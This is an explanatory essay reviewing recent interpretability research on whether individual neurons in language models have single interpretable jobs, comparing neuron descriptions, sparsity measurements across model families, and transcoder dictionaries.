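Most modern language models use gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the input, so their activations can be positive or negative. A negative activation subtracts the neuron's output vector instead of adding it. Cammarata therefore counts each neuron as two units, called poles, one for each sign. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable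 by its most generous measure, though it used a different model and cruder tools.

The estimate depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, but Cammarata treats these as offshoots of the main job. An automated tool had listed unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage changes with the threshold for weak activations, and with decisions such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing, but doesn't think the exact figure matters much.

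That may be true for someone who wants to start studying neurons, but it makes the 90 per cent hard to test. A chain of associations can connect almost any two topics, and "iy" and "do it yourself" would look unrelated to a judge who had not watched the neuron develop. A useful control would mix the strongest activations of two randomly chosen neurons and ask the same judge to name one main job. If the judge often succeeded, the estimate would depend more on the judge's ability to find connections than on the neurons.

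Other judges have reached very different figures. In Ye and colleagues' study, one person looked at the ten texts that most activated each of 50 neurons from Gemma-2-2B and saw no clear pattern for 36 neurons. The same person saw no pattern for 35 of 50 SAE latents, so they applied a strict standard to both. It is hard to say how much of the difference from Cammarata's figure comes from the model and how much from the method of judging.

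### Testing the descriptions

A more objective approach is to check whether a description predicts what the neuron does. Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) did this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They first tested how many neurons matter at a time. In each layer of the model, a router sends each word to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total, and keeping only the 320 with the strongest activations raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. If the loss had been 2.0, it would have risen to about 2.06, and the model would typically give the correct next word about 6 per cent less probability.

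They then traced which earlier parts of the network activated each neuron and which later parts used its output, and grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Counting a neuron's jobs by its connections depends less on a judge's sense of what is related, but someone still has to decide how similar two sets of connections must be to count as one mode.

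Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in several ways:

- A language model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95 per cent accuracy.
- A model simulated the neuron's activation word by word, in text where the neuron is strongly active. Putting these simulated values in place of the real ones recovered 73 per cent of the damage that switching off the neuron causes, as a share of the most that any simulation could recover.
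- A model wrote new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy to pass, since the description "Colorado" is enough to separate passages about Colorado from random text even if the neuron responds only to the state's ski resorts. The simulation test is much harder, because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron activates well enough to stand in for it. But this test covers only strong activations, where Tigges and colleagues find that neurons are easiest to describe. They also say some neurons really are polysemantic.

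Passing these tests would mean less if any direction in the hidden layer could do it, so Tigges and colleagues include random directions as baselines. A random direction mixes thousands of neurons, so any clear modes in its activations would have to come from the text or the description method.

### The texts used to judge a neuron

Random directions did produce clear patterns in an older study of the language model BERT. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the sentences that most activated each neuron in four collections of text. Neuron 221 seemed to represent questions about the meaning of songs in a set of Quora questions, and historical events or sentences that begin with a date in Wikipedia text. In novels, its top sentences described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. On average, each neuron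 showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

In a study of BERT, two raters both saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top sentences for neurons and 82 per cent of those for random directions, compared with 14 per cent of sets of random sentences. The neurons in this study were coordinates of BERT's final-layer state, not hidden units of its MLP blocks. The non-linear function in the MLP blocks does not single out those coordinates, so they should not be much easier to interpret than random directions. The result therefore leaves open whether MLP neurons are easier to interpret than random directions. The study also shows how easily a single collection of text can make a direction look simpler than it is.

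A commenter on the Goodfire work raised the same concern. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability is most useful for unexpected behaviour, so researchers should also test neurons on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. It suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The text-writing test of Tigges and colleagues goes beyond their collection of text, but it only partly answers the objection, because a model that writes text to fit a description is unlikely to reveal a second mode that the description left out.

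### What a neuron adds

Another way to identify a neuron's job is to look at its output instead of the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for questions about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). In both cases, the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream. An automated description based on what activates the neuron did not mention John. Describing the neuron by its output gives it one job instead of the two unrelated ones its inputs suggest.

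Shone and Dunlap, working on an Anthropic fellowship programme, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. This is evidence against a strong form of superposition, in which a neuron's output vector is an arbitrary mixture of unrelated concepts and the neuron adds all of them whenever it is active. But the finding does not rule out neurons that respond to several unrelated inputs, so its scope is narrower than that of Cammarata's estimate.

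Researchers also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This means they don't need a separate dictionary for each layer, as they would if "John" had a different direction in every one. Facts are still spread across neurons, since making a model get one wrong usually requires changing many of them, but those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact.

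*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares neurons with trained tools. It treats a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on and off, because the neuron adds a fixed vector only when the input activates it. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors steered the model about as well as trained methods did. Neurons are therefore useful without labels or extra training, but ICA components and SAE latents can also be about equally useful, even though they describe the same activations differently.

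### How many neurons a prediction needs

All of Tigges and colleagues' figures for sparsity come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It measured how many neurons each model must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

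| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The largest model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer for each token. Its residual stream has only 5,376 dimensions, so this is not the kind of sparse code that SAEs aim for. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons because they were explaining one choice between two verbs and held all the other neurons at their average values.

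The model that Tigges and colleagues used also looks less sparse when more of its neurons are counted. It has a shared expert that processes every token, and they left that expert untouched. Including its neurons in the count raises the share of active neurons their rule keeps from 7.8 to about 18 per cent. When all the neurons are ranked together, the share needed falls to 12 per cent.

The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, each neuron's strongest activations fell on only a few different tokens, as expected of a neuron with a single function. But when inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with k-means instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens first. This may not be true of Goodfire's model, where the choice of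 expert depends much less on the token's identity.

These results weaken the case that neurons give a concise account of everything a large model does on one token. They do not show that individual neurons are hard to interpret, so they do not support the stronger conclusion that neurons are "not already clean". Setting weak activations to zero is also a crude test, because many small contributions may add up to a simple overall shift. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the strongest neurons in Gemma 3 4B and trained one linear map to correct the MLP block's output. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original than trained dictionaries did, although the reconstruction error was substantially higher.

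### When neurons and dictionaries agree

The dictionaries in that comparison were transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input. Because a transcoder imitates the calculation the neurons perform, researchers can compare its latents directly with neurons.

Ye and colleagues compared neurons' output vectors with transcoder atoms in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and found little overlap. Only 5.7 per cent of neurons had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to their output vector, and 41 per cent had none above 0.3. Shabalin and Piotrowski found much more overlap in 13 public transcoders. They count a latent as a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions both match the same neuron, with a similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6 to 37 per cent of the dictionary, a share that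 rose with model size, but accounted for 58 to 83 per cent of all latent activity.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. Ye and colleagues used a stricter threshold, counted neurons instead of activity, and studied a middle layer, where neuron features are only starting to become common. Their transcoder also had fewer than two latents per neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski advise using at least four.

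Two further results suggest that the neuron features are the more reliable part of the dictionary. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained transcoders with a different random start, most of the latents that reappeared were neuron features, except in the largest dictionary, where the share was just under half. They also compared how small changes in the input affect the outputs of the transcoder and the real MLP block. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the full transcoder and its neuron features alone both scored about 0.3, and the remaining latents scored about 0.05.

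But this agreement is fairly weak evidence, because copying neurons is an obvious way to imitate an MLP block whether or not the neurons correspond to concepts. The training setup can also produce the agreement. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the latents at neuron directions, the share of latents whose encoder similarity to some neuron was above 0.5 rose from 11 to 92 per cent, with little loss in reconstruction quality.

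Agreement between latents and neurons would be convincing only if the dictionary did not start from the neurons. Its latents should match neurons in both encoder and decoder, be active on the same words, and reappear when researchers retrain the dictionary. Switching off a latent should have the same effect as switching off its neuron. Few important latents or neurons should lack a match. Current transcoders meet only part of this standard. Latents that match neurons are active only about a third as often as those neurons, so a latent may capture a neuron's main function but miss its weaker activations.

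Dictionaries seem to separate some concepts better than neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for detectors of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best transcoder latent was most active on the right phrase in 76 per cent of cases, while the best neuron almost never was. In another example, Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red" using three polysemantic neurons in one layer, and the transcoder combined two to four neurons into latents specifically for red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents such concepts as units. One way to find out would be to check whether later layers respond to the neurons together in a way they do not respond to any of them alone.
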